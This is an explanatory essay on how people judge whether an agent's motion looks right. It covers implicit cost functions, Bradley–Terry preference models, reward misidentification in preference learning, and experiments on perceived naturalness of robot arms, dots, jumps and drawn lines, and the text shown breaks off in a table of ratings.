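# What people look for when they judge whether an agent's behaviour looks right

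## What it means to say that a judge has a cost function

People who watch a robot arm, a game character or a software agent soon judge whether it is behaving as it should, but often cannot say what they based the judgement on. Researchers in psychology, robotics and machine learning try to infer the criteria behind these judgements. They usually represent the criteria as a cost function, a rule that gives each behaviour a number, with lower numbers for better behaviour. Roughness, wasted effort or an unclear purpose might each raise the number. A viewer's implicit cost function is the one that best explains that viewer's judgements, whether or not the viewer could state it. This matters to engineers because they now train robots and AI systems on human judgements, and a system trained that way can learn whatever its viewers reward, including things that have little to do with the task.

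In *Analysis of User Preferences for Robot Motions in Immersive Telepresence*, Mimnaugh, Suomalainen and colleagues (2021) used virtual-reality headsets to show 36 people three recorded tours of a simulated museum, seen from the position of a moving robot. The shortest route had four turns, and a longer one had only two. The robot moved forward at one metre per second on both. The third route was a smooth curve, which the robot followed at about half that speed. Each viewer then chose the tour they preferred, the tour they found most comfortable and the tour they found most natural.

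| Route | Length | Turns | Nearest wall | Preferred | Most comfortable | Most natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 62.6 m | 4 | 0.4 m | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Fewest turns | 72 m | 2 | 1 m | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Smooth curve | 67.2 m | continuous | 0.3 m | 4 | 2 | 9 |

More people preferred the shortest route (20) than the route with the fewest turns (12). They may have preferred it because it was shorter, but it also ran closer to the walls and gave a better view of the paintings and statues. We cannot tell from these counts alone which explanation is right.

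A trajectory is the whole course of a behaviour over time, such as the robot's path and speed through the museum or the steps a software agent takes. Task success means that the behaviour achieved its goal, measured without asking the viewer. Approval is the viewer's judgement that a behaviour is good, or that it is the better of two. The museum tours had the same task success but different levels of approval. A pairwise preference is a viewer's choice of the better of two behaviours seen together. Preference learning means training a system on such choices, commonly with a reward model, which researchers fit to the choices and then use to score behaviour during training. The score is a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed.

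### Four questions for the viewer

In some studies, viewers judge whether a behaviour looks natural. In others, they judge whether it looks human, whether it is what they expected, or which of two behaviours they prefer. The evidence is against treating these judgements as interchangeable measures of quality.

In the museum, nine people chose the smooth curve as the most natural tour but only four preferred it. Viewers who found one of the other two routes most natural tended to prefer that route. Naturalness and comfort showed no significant association. Part of the difficulty is the word "natural", which the questionnaire defined as how the viewers would have moved had they been in control. *Defining Preferred and Natural Robot Motions in Immersive Telepresence* (2021), a companion paper by the same team, found no widely accepted definition of natural motion for mobile robots, and the team's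 viewers did not share one either. Fifteen comments on naturalness concerned the turns, thirteen the distance to walls and objects, and fifteen the route as a whole. Some viewers had a museum visitor in mind, and one of them liked the smooth curve because it seemed to hesitate as visitors do. Others were thinking of how people walk anywhere.

Human-likeness is how much a behaviour seems like a person's. A motion can score poorly on it and still do well on other questions. In *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (2022), people rated several ways for a robot arm to hand over an object, and gave substantially lower average scores for "human-like" and "natural" than for the rest of the questionnaire. The paper suggests that a more human-like machine might raise those scores. If so, they depend partly on the robot's body, which limits how much adjusting the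 path can improve them.

Expectation also differs from preference, since a viewer who knows a machine well may correctly expect a jerky start and still dislike it. Roboticists also distinguish predictability, which is how well behaviour matches what a viewer who knows the goal expects, from legibility, which is how quickly a viewer who does not know the goal can infer it. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people who had judged a robot's handwriting largely agreed that they preferred human-like behaviour, with a mean of 3.76 out of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.62. Their ratings on predictability averaged 3.52 and spread almost twice as widely.

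People may want an agent to behave differently from the way they behave themselves. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator and later rode as passengers in simulated autonomous cars. One car gave a disguised replay of the student's own driving, and the others drove aggressively, defensively or like another participant. On the whole, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own.

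Even the wording of the preference question may affect the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short paths through a delivery game. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another which path had "better immediate outcomes", and a third which path "reflects better decision-making". The second question was meant to encourage people to judge a path by the reward collected along it (partial return), and the third by how far its decisions fall short of the best available (regret). Each group had nine people. The shifts were small, and only the "immediate outcomes" wording produced a significant one. This evidence is modest, but it is a reason to record the exact question along with the answers.

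### From costs to choices

Judges may answer the same question differently a second time, so a cost function needs a rule for how often they pick the behaviour with the lower cost. The common rule is the Bradley–Terry model. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) gives the original form, in which each item has a positive "worth" and the probability that a judge picks one item over another is the first item's worth divided by the sum of both worths. Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, but the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same rule for chess players in 1929.

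Suppose that worth falls exponentially as cost rises, so that clip A has the worth exp(−C(A)). The rule then becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[C(B) − C(A)])).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the cost difference. Equal costs give a probability of 0.5, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A becomes cheaper than B. The cost itself is often a weighted sum of features,

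C = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …,

where each feature f is some measurable property of the clip and its weight w is the cost of one unit of that property. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* credits this form, with the logarithm of worth as a weighted sum of measured variables, to A. Springall. Preference learning uses the same logistic rule for trajectories. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, for instance, add up a reward for every step and compare the totals.

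Suppose clip A has length 10 and roughness 3, and clip B has length 11 and roughness 1. If each feature has a weight of 1, A has a cost of 10 + 3 = 13 and B has a cost of 11 + 1 = 12. C(B) − C(A) is therefore −1, and the logistic function of −1 is 0.27, so the viewer prefers A with probability 0.27 and B with probability 0.73. If the roughness weight falls to 0.25, A's cost is 10.75, B's is 11.25, and the probability of preferring B drops to 0.38. The viewer is equally likely to prefer either clip at a roughness weight of 0.5, where B's two fewer units of roughness exactly offset its one extra unit of length.

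Researchers run this calculation backwards, starting from recorded choices and looking for the weights, or worths, that make those choices most probable. Bradley fits worths to 372 choices among four variations of one product in a taste test. No taster compared variation 3 with variation 4, but the fitted worths of these variations, 0.229 and 0.143, imply that tasters would choose variation 3 about 62 per cent of the time.

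### What "implicit" claims

An implicit cost function gives only a prediction of that sort. The viewer's brain need not measure length and roughness, multiply them by weights and add up the results. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone proposed a different account, in which each item produces an inner sensation that varies from one occasion to the next and the judge reports which sensation was stronger. Bradley notes that this model and the Bradley–Terry model give very similar results in applications. The Bradley–Terry model can also be derived in other ways, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the more notable ones. A good fit is therefore poor evidence about the process that produced the choices.

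The weighted sum may only approximate the rule a judge uses. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites interviews by Keswani and colleagues in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules to judge who should receive a donated kidney. If someone ignores roughness up to a limit and rejects any clip beyond it, no single weight describes how much each unit of roughness matters to them. A fitted weight might still predict most of that person's choices, with the errors concentrated near the limit.

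### Why different functions fit the same choices

Different weights can predict the same choice between the two clips above. Weights of 1 on length and 1 on roughness give B a 0.73 probability of being chosen. Weights of 0 and 0.5, which describe a viewer indifferent to length, give the same probability, as do weights of 3 and 2, which describe a viewer who minds length more than roughness. These viewers would respond differently to two equally rough clips of lengths 10 and 12. The viewer indifferent to length would choose at random, while the viewer with a length weight of 3 would almost always choose the shorter clip.

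The overall size of the weights is also ambiguous, because large weights may come from strong feelings or merely from consistent answers. Doubling both of the original weights raises the probability of preferring B from 0.73 to 0.88 but does not change the trade-off between length and roughness. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing the amount of randomness in the choices. A comparison between two viewers therefore has to use the ratios of their weights.

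Unlimited data would not remove every ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and showed that an inconsistent viewer can reveal more than a consistent one. If a person picks B every time, we learn only that B has the lower cost, but if they pick it 73 per cent of the time, we can also calculate how much lower, provided that the inconsistency follows the Bradley–Terry pattern exactly and its level is known. Under that strong assumption, unlimited comparisons of fragments of every length would determine the reward of every possible step. Comparisons of whole trajectories would still leave some freedom, because a reward function can add a bonus on entry to a state and subtract it on exit without affecting any choice. This freedom is harmless if the only aim is to find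 the best behaviour in the same environment. The ambiguity is worse without any noise, because two reward functions can then agree on every choice and still differ on which behaviour is best, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves.

With finite data, a reward model can learn a feature that only correlates with the right one. Tien and colleagues generated 52,326 artificial preferences for each of three simulated tasks from a known reward function, so they could compare the fitted reward model with the true one. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. The reward model correctly predicted 97.6 per cent of preferences outside its training data. But most of the example motions approached the mouth from the front, and the model had learned the spoon's signed position relative to the mouth instead of its distance from it. A robot trained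 on this model moved the spoon towards the back of the head and even behind it. It succeeded in 60 per cent of trials, against 99 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward, but the reward model gave the worse robot more than twice the score of the better one. In a reaching task, the reward model's accuracy was 96.6 per cent and the robot's success rate was 10 per cent. A reward model's accuracy on clips like those it was fitted to is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the new behaviour that training produces.

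The choice of examples can also distort how important two criteria appear. Kitch and Shah prove, for overall scores rather than pairwise choices, that an uneven sample can reverse the criteria's order of importance in a linear fit. For example, a judge might treat two criteria alike, giving a 1 to items that meet both and a 0 to everything else. If three times as many sampled items meet only criterion 1 as meet only criterion 2, a plain weighted sum will give criterion 1 a third of the weight of criterion 2.

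Pooling several judges hides disagreement. In a small test that Bradley describes, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. One taster chose diet 1 in one of ten comparisons and diet 3 in seven of ten, while the other chose diet 1 in seven and diet 3 in three. Their combined counts for the three diets were 8, 12 and 10, which looks like near indifference, so a cost function fitted to the pooled choices would describe neither taster.

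### The reasons viewers give

Asking people what influenced their judgements seems quicker than fitting weights to those judgements. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, viewers of robot handwriting rated the factors behind their judgements of human-likeness on a five-point scale. Geometric positioning scored highest at 3.71, followed by stroke order and applied force, and speed scored lowest at 2.81. These ratings are the viewers' opinions about what influenced them. To learn how much speed actually mattered, a researcher would have to show the same letters written at different speeds and see whether the judgements changed.

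The reasons people give may not match their choices, even within one study. When Mimnaugh and colleagues asked people why they preferred a particular museum tour, comfort came up more often than any other reason. But the viewers who found the two-turn route most comfortable split evenly between preferring it and preferring the shortest route. Comfort was clearly part of what they weighed, but a cost function based on comfort alone would have wrongly predicted the preferences of half of these viewers.

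People may also be mistaken about the standard they are applying. The students in the driving simulator tended to prefer the style they believed to be their own (a correlation of 0.86), but that believed style had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. On each task, roughly half to two-thirds of them failed to recognise their own driving. One student, during an exact replay of their own driving, told Basu and colleagues that the car was leaving a lot of room, "more than I would have probably".

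## Moving dots: when motion looks steady or natural

People can recognise a moving person from about a dozen points of light. In the early 1970s the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson attached small lights to actors' joints and filmed them so that only the lights showed. Adults who watched these point-light displays had a vivid impression of someone walking, dancing or cycling, and needed only about a fifth of a second to recognise a walk. Viewers recognised nothing in single frames from such films, as Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007) note in *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions*.

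A point-light display removes the face, the clothes and the outline of the body, so the viewer has only movement to judge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Up, Down, Right, Left* describes an experiment by Nikolaus Troje, who hid an 11-dot walker among 100 other dots. Viewers almost always knew which way the walker was facing. They could still tell after Troje scrambled the positions of the 11 dots so that they no longer formed a body, so they were relying on the paths of individual dots, especially those of the feet. When the display was upside down, they could no longer tell which way the walker was facing.

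### A dot that only seems to move steadily

Even a single dot can evoke expectations about human movement. People who draw a curve slow down where it bends sharply, as Binet and Courtier reported in the nineteenth century. In 1983 Lacquaniti, Terzuolo and Viviani turned this observation into a formula, the two-thirds power law:

ω = k C^(2/3),

where ω is the angular speed of the hand, C is the curvature of the path and k is roughly constant over long stretches of a movement. Curvature is 1/r, where r is the radius of the circle that best fits the path at that point. Ordinary speed v is ω times r, so the law also has the form

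v = k r^(1/3).

An ellipse three times as long as it is wide, with half-lengths of 3 and 1, has a radius of curvature of 3²/1 = 9 in the middle of each flat side and 1²/3 = 1/3 at each sharp end. The first radius is 27 times the second, and the cube root of 27 is 3, so a hand that follows the law moves three times as fast in the middle of a flat side as at a sharp end. The law applies well beyond drawing. *Biological kinematics* (2025), a review of how researchers calculate it, lists foot movements, walked paths, tongue movements and smooth eye movements that follow a target.

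*Biological Movements Look Uniform* (Viviani and Stucchi, 1992) reports six experiments on how people perceive the speed of a moving dot. Viewers adjusted the speed pattern of a dot on a curved path until it seemed to move at constant speed. They chose patterns close to those of human drawing, in which the dot's speed varied by more than 200 per cent. A dot moving at constant speed looked strongly uneven. Showing viewers true constant speed did not remove the illusion, so the lack of an example for comparison does not explain it.

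In *Visual tuning to kinematics of biological motion* (de'Sperati and Stucchi, 1995), viewers watched a dot circle an ellipse every 3.85 seconds and pressed two keys to change the exponent β in v = k r^β. An exponent of 0 gives constant speed, and an exponent of 1/3 gives the power law. The lap time stayed the same, so viewers could not use it as a clue. The 22 viewers' average exponents ranged from 0.175 to 0.220, depending on the ellipse and where they looked. Another 14 viewers saw dots at three speeds, and their average exponents ranged from 0.18 to 0.26, with higher values for faster dots.

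These exponents are well above 0 but clearly below 1/3. The narrowest ellipse was about four times as long as it was wide. With an exponent of 0.22, a dot on it moves about two and a half times as fast along the flat sides as at the ends, whereas an exponent of 1/3 would make it four times as fast. De'Sperati and Stucchi describe their values as very similar to those of 1992. The 1992 claim that a dot looks steady if and only if it satisfies the human constraint is therefore too strong, but the illusion is large and repeatable.

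The path and speed of a dot also affect each other in perception. In a 1989 experiment, Viviani and Stucchi moved a dot around a true circle but slowed it at three and nine o'clock, as a hand would slow at the ends of a flat ellipse. Viewers saw the dot trace an ellipse.

### Does the viewer's own body set the standard?

Viviani and Stucchi attributed the illusion to the viewer's motor system, the parts of the nervous system that plan and control movement. They proposed that people implicitly know how their own hands would travel along the path, and that motion matching this knowledge looks steady. The psychologist Sverker Runeson had offered a more general explanation. He argued that people learn the regularities of the visible world, including the effects of gravity, and do not notice changes of speed that are part of a familiar natural event. If so, human movement would be one familiar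 event among many, and viewers could learn how hands move by watching them.

The motor system could produce the illusion through eye movements. The eyes tend to follow a moving dot, and their movements obey the power law, so the brain might judge the dot's speed from the commands it sends to the eye muscles. De'Sperati and Stucchi tested this by asking viewers to stare at a fixed mark during half of the trials. The chosen exponents hardly changed, which rules out this explanation but leaves open a more central motor one.

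Brain scans give the central version some support. Eran Dayan, Tamar Flash and colleagues (2007) showed people a cloud of dots that travelled around an ellipse in one of three ways: at constant speed, according to the power law, or with the law's pattern reversed, so that the cloud sped up at the bends. The viewers fixed their eyes on the centre while a scanner recorded their brain activity, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Observing the Law* (2008). Motion that obeyed the law produced a much stronger response in areas involved in making movements, seeing motion and watching actions. *Motor invariants in action execution and perception* (Torricelli, Tomassini and colleagues, 2023), a review that favours the motor account, lists the primary motor cortex and the premotor cortex among these areas.

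Activity in a motor area does not show that the area produces the judgement, since the activity could result from recognising something familiar. Torricelli and colleagues also describe an experiment by Agosta and colleagues, who stimulated the hand area of the motor cortex with magnetic pulses while people watched a dot or a human figure on a screen. Watching either one affected how readily the motor system responded, but the response followed the speed of the motion from moment to moment only with the human figure. A dot seems to engage the motor system, but less precisely than a body does.

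Better evidence would come from people who move differently. *Altered Perceptual Sensitivity to Kinematic Invariants in Parkinson's Disease* (2012) reports that people with this movement disorder differ in their sensitivity to regularities such as the power law. The motor account predicts this, although Parkinson's can also affect vision and the sense of time. Healthy people also seem to have a fairly exact model of their own movements that they can use without moving. In *The Relation between Geometry and Time in Mental Actions* (2012), the time people took to imagine a movement closely matched the time they took to make it, and depended on the shape of the path.

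Another regularity of human movement, Fitts's law, describes the trade-off between speed and accuracy. The time MT that a person needs to move to a target is

MT = a + b log₂(2A/W),

where A is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. For a target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away, the logarithm is log₂(16) = 4. Halving the width or doubling the distance raises it to 5, so either change adds the same amount of time, b.

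Grosjean and colleagues (2007), in *Fitts's Law Holds for Action Perception*, asked whether people apply this trade-off to others. They alternated pictures of a man's arm at two targets, so that the arm appeared to move back and forth, and varied the targets' width, the distance between them and the speed of the movement. Viewers reported whether the man could move that fast without missing. The movement times they judged just possible followed Fitts's law almost perfectly (r² = 0.96). A later experiment with a robot arm gave a similar fit (r² = 0.93).

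The robot result is hard to interpret because viewers may have imagined making the movement themselves, as the motor account suggests, or they may have applied what they had learned from watching people reach. Either way, they judged the robot by the kind of limit that people have. An industrial robot may be both faster and more accurate than a person, so viewers who apply Fitts's law to it may expect it to miss when it will not.

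### Pendulums, springs and gravity

The clearest evidence for visual learning comes from motion that the power law does not cover. In *Implied Dynamics Biases the Visual Perception of Velocity*, La Scaleia, Zago and colleagues (2014) showed 12 people a dot that swung back and forth along part of a circle, like the weight at the end of an invisible pendulum. The viewers stepped through 21 speed patterns and picked the one in which the speed looked constant. They chose patterns close to that of a real pendulum, which is fastest in the middle and stops briefly at each end. Slowing down for bends could not explain this preference, because the curvature was the same all along the path.

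A weight on a spring moves in nearly the same way as a pendulum, but only the pendulum has to hang. La Scaleia and colleagues used this difference to look for an effect of gravity. They turned the display on its side and upside down, and found that the bias towards pendulum-like motion was most consistent when the imaginary pendulum hung downwards. The bias disappeared when the dot moved in one direction only, along paths that suited neither a pendulum nor a spring. Paolo Viviani, who had proposed the motor explanation in 1992, co-wrote the paper.

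The result weakens the original argument from ellipses, because motion that obeys the power law around an ellipse is mathematically the sum of two spring-like oscillations at right angles. Someone who had learned how springs and pendulums move might see it as steady without using their own motor system. A defender of the motor account could reply that arms and legs also swing. The irregular curves that Viviani and Stucchi also used support the account better, since no simple spring or pendulum would follow them.

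Muscles determine how a jump begins, but gravity determines how the body as a whole rises and falls once the feet leave the ground. In *Computational account for the naturalness perception of others' jumping motion*, Yokosaka, Ujitoko and Kawabe (2024) took five people's jumps from an existing motion-capture database and turned them into point-light displays. They multiplied the height of each jump by one of nine factors, from 0.50 to 2.01, and its duration by one of nine factors over the same range. Thirty-two people rated how natural the speed of the jump looked in each of the 81 combinations.

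Under constant gravity, the height of a jump grows with the square of its duration. A jump of twice the original height therefore has to last √2, or about 1.41, times as long. The researchers measured how far each altered jump departed from this rule with

d = |log T − log √H|.

This is a cost function that equals zero for any jump that Earth's gravity allows. The average ratings fell as its value rose, with a correlation of −0.90. Jumps that nobody had made could still look natural if their duration was right for their height. The correlation would probably be lower for any one viewer's ratings, because averaging over 32 people removes much of the noise.

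The formula doesn't account for one pattern in the ratings. A jump twice as high and half as long implies gravity eight times as strong as Earth's, while a jump half as high and twice as long implies gravity one-eighth as strong. Both have the same d, but viewers found the high, fast jump less natural. To explain this, Yokosaka and colleagues supposed that a viewer notes the speed at take-off, predicts the rest of the jump and compares the prediction with what follows. Errors in predicted speed correlated with the ratings at −0.89 and reproduced the difference between fast and slow jumps. Errors in predicted height correlated much less strongly, at −0.58. The fit was best when the assumed gravity was close to Earth's.

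Even so, the experiment could not show that viewers track speed throughout the jump. Errors in speed and duration were exactly proportional in these stimuli, so viewers might only compare how long the jump lasts with how long it should last. According to the paper, a jump of ten metres would also look unnatural, however well it obeyed gravity. A full cost function for jumps would need another term for what a body of the jumper's size can do, and probably more for the crouch and the landing, which the displays left out.

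People's expectations about falling objects do not always match physics. Yokosaka and colleagues cite studies in which viewers found it more natural for larger objects to fall faster, and others in which people accepted distorted paths for a thrown ball. In one study, dots that bounced under weaker gravity than Earth's gave the impression of a physical bounce, while dots that bounced under Earth's gravity looked alive. The learning account has to allow for these errors, because a lifetime of watching things fall should have corrected them if experience alone set the standard.

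### Newborns and autistic adults

Méary and colleagues tested 84 newborns, who were about four days old and had had little practice at moving and almost none at seeing. Recordings from 51 of them were usable. Each baby saw two dots side by side, both travelling around a circle or both around an ellipse. One dot obeyed the power law, and the other broke it because the researchers had given it the speed pattern of the other shape. The lawful dot moved at constant speed on the circle but at varying speed on the ellipse, so a simple liking for either kind of speed could not explain a consistent preference across the two shapes.

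The babies looked at the unlawful dots for an average of 26.1 seconds and at the lawful ones for 20.5. The effect was small, explaining about 4 per cent of the variance in looking time, and when the two halves of the session were tested separately, it was statistically significant only in the first. The babies may have looked longer at the unlawful motion because it surprised them or because their eyes had more trouble following it, so longer looking doesn't show approval.

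If the difference is real, neither account explains it easily. Méary and colleagues think the regularity is more likely built into the brain areas that process visual motion. Pollick and Sapiro had already proposed a purely visual, geometric explanation of the power law. If a dot moves steadily around a circle and someone then squashes the whole picture into an ellipse, the dot's new motion obeys the law exactly. A visual system that ignored this kind of squashing would treat the two motions as equally steady. Viewing a circle at a slant squashes its image in a similar way. Viviani and Stucchi considered whether viewers of the ellipse were seeing a tilted circle, and concluded that this could not explain all of their results.

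Adults also find motion easier to pick out when it violates the two-thirds power law. In *Enhanced discriminability for nonbiological motion violating the two-thirds power law*, Salomon and colleagues (2016) partly hid moving targets from viewers and found that motion that followed the law took longer to discriminate than motion at constant speed or motion that broke the law in other ways. The more natural a motion looked, the harder it was to discriminate. Perhaps viewers call motion "natural" when nothing in it catches their attention, rather than because they detect a particular quality in it.

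In *Reduced sensitivity to minimum-jerk biological motion in autism spectrum conditions*, Cook, Saygin and colleagues (2009) measured how unnatural motion must be before people notice. Viewers saw a hand moving up and down or a tennis ball falling. The natural hand motion followed a smooth speed pattern typical of human movement, and the natural ball motion followed gravity. The researchers blended each natural motion with constant-speed motion and asked which of two clips looked less natural. They adjusted the blend to find each viewer's threshold, the share of constant speed the viewer needed to pick out the altered clip reliably, so a lower threshold means higher sensitivity.

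| Viewers | Hand | Falling ball |
|---|---|---|
| 16 autistic adults | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 16 other adults | 0.29 | 0.48 |

The groups differed significantly on the hand but not on the ball. Comparing hand and ball within a group is harder to interpret, because the ball moved faster and further. Cook and colleagues suggest that autistic people may have spent less time as children watching others move, and so learned less about human motion. That would fit the learning account. But *Motor Control Adherence to the Two-thirds Power Law Differs in Autistic Development* (2024) reports that autistic people's own movements follow the power law differently, which would fit the motor account equally well. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to change how people move without changing what they see, or the reverse.

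### Machines without a human body

So far, visual learning explains more of the results than motor knowledge does, because it applies to pendulums and falling objects as well as hands. The motor system may still sharpen judgements of human movement. Gravity may matter to both vision and the motor system, because *Gravity Cues Embedded in the Kinematics of Human Motion* (Cignetti, Chabeauti and colleagues, 2017) found that visual and motor-related areas of the brain both detect its effects in moving bodies.

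The accounts make different predictions about machines. If viewers rely on their own motor system, they should have firm expectations about how a robot arm moves and weak ones about a machine with no limbs, and years of watching robots should change little. If they rely on visual learning, they should judge a machine by whatever familiar thing its motion resembles, and people who work beside robots should gradually come to find robotic motion normal. The illusion persists even when viewers are shown examples of true constant speed. This is evidence against rapid change, but a laboratory session is too short to rule out slower change over a year in a factory.

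Viewers can apply human standards of motion to a machine without a human body, since they expect even a dot to slow down for bends. The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. Torricelli and colleagues suspect that these fine regularities of speed matter less when viewers have other reliable information. Viewers of a real robot have plenty, such as its shape, its surroundings and the object it is reaching for. These experiments also did not test which motion viewers preferred, and the museum tours showed that the most natural motion need not be the favourite.

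Gravity is a different kind of criterion because a physical robot's jumps always follow the rule linking height and duration. Animated characters can break that rule, and so can simulated ones if their designers set gravity wrongly.

The slowing that people expect at bends may conflict with the task. Suppose a robot has to lay an even line of glue around an oval lid. If the glue flows at a constant rate, the robot has to move at a constant speed, and it will probably seem to a person watching to rush around the ends. A robot that slowed down at the ends would look steadier but leave too much glue there.

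## Arms and hands: whether the smoothest motion is the one people like

A hand reaching for a cup usually travels in a nearly straight line, and its speed rises once and falls once, though many other paths and speeds are possible. In the early 1980s Neville Hogan proposed that people move this way because it is the smoothest way to cover the distance, and in 1985 he and Tamar Flash worked out the idea for reaches in a horizontal plane. They measured roughness by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers on a bus feel when the driver brakes suddenly.

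### The smoothest reach

The minimum-jerk cost of a movement that lasts T seconds is

C = ∫₀ᵀ (d³x/dt³)² dt,

where x is the position of the hand and its third derivative is the jerk. Squaring the jerk makes sudden increases and decreases in acceleration count alike, and makes one large jolt cost more than several small ones.

The calculus of variations, which finds the best curve rather than the best number, shows that the sixth derivative of position must be zero in the cheapest movement. Position is therefore a fifth-degree polynomial in time, with six coefficients. If the hand has no speed or acceleration at either end, the position, speed and acceleration at the start and finish supply six conditions, which fix all the coefficients:

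x(t) = D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), where s = t/T.

Here D is the distance and s is the fraction of the time that has passed. The speed is the derivative of this curve,

v(t) = 30(D/T) s²(1 − s)²,

which is a symmetrical bell. It peaks halfway through, at 30/16 = 1.875 times the average speed. A reach of 30 centimetres in 0.6 seconds averages 0.5 metres per second, so it peaks at about 0.94 metres per second.

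Substituting the solution into the cost function gives 720D²/T⁵. Doubling the duration of a reach therefore divides its cost by 32, and the cost keeps falling towards zero as the reach gets slower. The theory needs another explanation for why people hurry, and experiments on smoothness need to keep duration constant.

Industrial robots, by contrast, usually speed up at a constant rate, travel at a constant speed and slow down at a constant rate. A graph of their speed over time looks like a trapezium. Acceleration changes abruptly at each corner, so in theory the jerk there is infinite.

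### Other things an arm might minimise

Minimum jerk ignores the weight of the arm. A rival theory, minimum torque change, accounts for it by penalising rapid changes in torque, the turning force at the shoulder and elbow. Another, minimum endpoint variance, is based on the fact that strong signals to the muscles are noisier than weak ones. In this theory, the best movement is the one with the least scatter in where the hand lands, and smoothness is a by-product of accuracy. People may also choose movements that save energy.

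Most of these theories predict nearly straight paths and bell-shaped speeds for ordinary reaches, so measuring ordinary reaches cannot show which theory is right. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011) therefore used a task for which the predictions differ. Twenty people sat in front of a vertical bar 2.5 metres high, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip at any height they chose. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures. Most people still kept to a small part of the bar.

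The researchers then used inverse optimal control, which works back from observed movements to the cost function they appear to minimise. They started with eight candidate terms for this function and a guess at the weight of each. A computer calculated the reach that minimised the function from each of the five postures and compared it with the person's average path. It then adjusted the weights and tried again. The analysis took roughly 10,000 such calculations.

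A mixture fitted best. On average, mechanical energy made up about 40 per cent of the total cost and smoothness of the joint angles about 35 per cent. The jerk of the hand contributed little, and torque change almost nothing. Energy had about ten times the weight of joint acceleration, but the two are in different units and contributed similar amounts to the total, so the weights alone would have been misleading.

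Neither joint smoothness nor energy could explain the paths alone. From two of the postures, joint smoothness predicted a path that bent the wrong way, while energy exaggerated the bend people made. The mixture got the curvature right, but joint smoothness alone better predicted where people touched the bar, with an average error of about 5 centimetres compared with 8 for the mixture. Two people touched the bar at widely scattered points, and the fitted costs for both contained no energy term. The method is limited to the costs the researchers supply, in this case eight, so one they left out might have done better.

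The mixture of costs also changes with speed and load. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, Vu, Isableu and Berret (2016) had people point to a horizontal surface at three speeds, with and without a weight on the forearm. When people moved faster or carried the weight, costs based on forces and energy generally counted for more, and costs based purely on the shape of the movement counted for less.

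Viewers can see the path and speed of a hand, but they have to guess at torques and energy. A viewer could therefore share the mover's preference for smooth motion without sharing the mover's whole cost function. Most experiments on viewers have varied smoothness or speed.

### Nine levels of roughness

Hirose and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated jerk as an indicator of affinity for artificial agent kinematics*, looked for the level of jerk that viewers find best. They first recorded 21 people pinching a small eraser between finger and thumb. The index finger's average jerk, ignoring its sign, was 50,000 degrees per second cubed, compared with 20,000 for a minimum-jerk movement of a robotic hand doing the same thing. One person's jerk was slightly below this minimum because they moved more slowly or less far than the robot, which again shows how much jerk depends on duration and distance.

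The team then made nine animations of the robotic hand closing in 0.4 seconds. One had minimum jerk, and the other eight added smooth random wobbles of increasing size. The smallest wobble brought the jerk up to the human average. Twenty-two people saw every pair of animations twice on a laptop and each time chose the one they found "most natural". The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the choices.

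Viewers generally chose the smoother hand. They preferred the animation with human-like jerk, followed by the one with minimum jerk, but the difference was too small to show whether approval falls or levels off as jerk nears the minimum. Nine other people then compared the same movements in virtual reality, where they could turn the hands and look at them from any side. Their choices gave much stronger evidence that approval falls. They most often chose the animation with the second-smallest wobble, though not clearly more often than the next smoother and next rougher ones, and hardly ever chose the four roughest.

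If the downturn is real, a cost function for these viewers needs a term such as (J − J*)², where J is the jerk of the clip and J* is the level the viewer considers right. This term penalises motion that is too smooth as well as motion that is too rough, which simply multiplying jerk by a weight can't do. Perhaps people expect a little unsteadiness in anything shaped like a hand.

The evidence for this is thin. Each level of jerk had only one animation, so the winner may have been chosen for its particular wobble rather than its level of jerk. A reviewer quoted in PeerJ's *Review History* thought 22 people and one robotic hand were not enough to support a claim about preferences, and testing nine more people in virtual reality does little to address that objection. The paper also presents its results as preferences, although viewers chose the hand they found most natural, not the one they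 liked best.

### Lines that a person might have drawn

In *A dot that went for a walk*, Chamberlain, Berio and colleagues (2021) asked about liking as well as naturalness. They made three-second videos of a line being drawn in the style of a graffiti tag. Some lines moved at constant speed, some followed the minimum-jerk rule, and others followed the sigma-lognormal model, which builds a movement from overlapping strokes, each with a lopsided bell-shaped speed curve. Unlike minimum jerk, this model allows for Berret and colleagues' finding that people spend only about 42 per cent of a reach speeding up and the rest slowing down.

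In the first experiment, 40 students rated all the videos from 1 to 7, first for pleasantness and then for naturalness. In the second, 20 students rated pleasantness and 20 others rated naturalness, so that one rating could not influence the other.

| Speed pattern | Pleasant, first experiment | Natural, first experiment | Pleasant, second experiment | Natural, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
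| Sigma-lognormal | 4.12 | 3.99 | 3.78 | 3.92 |
| Minimum jerk | 4.09 | 3.98 | 3.96 | 4.02 |
| Constant speed | 3.97 | 3.84 | 3.78 | 3.79 |

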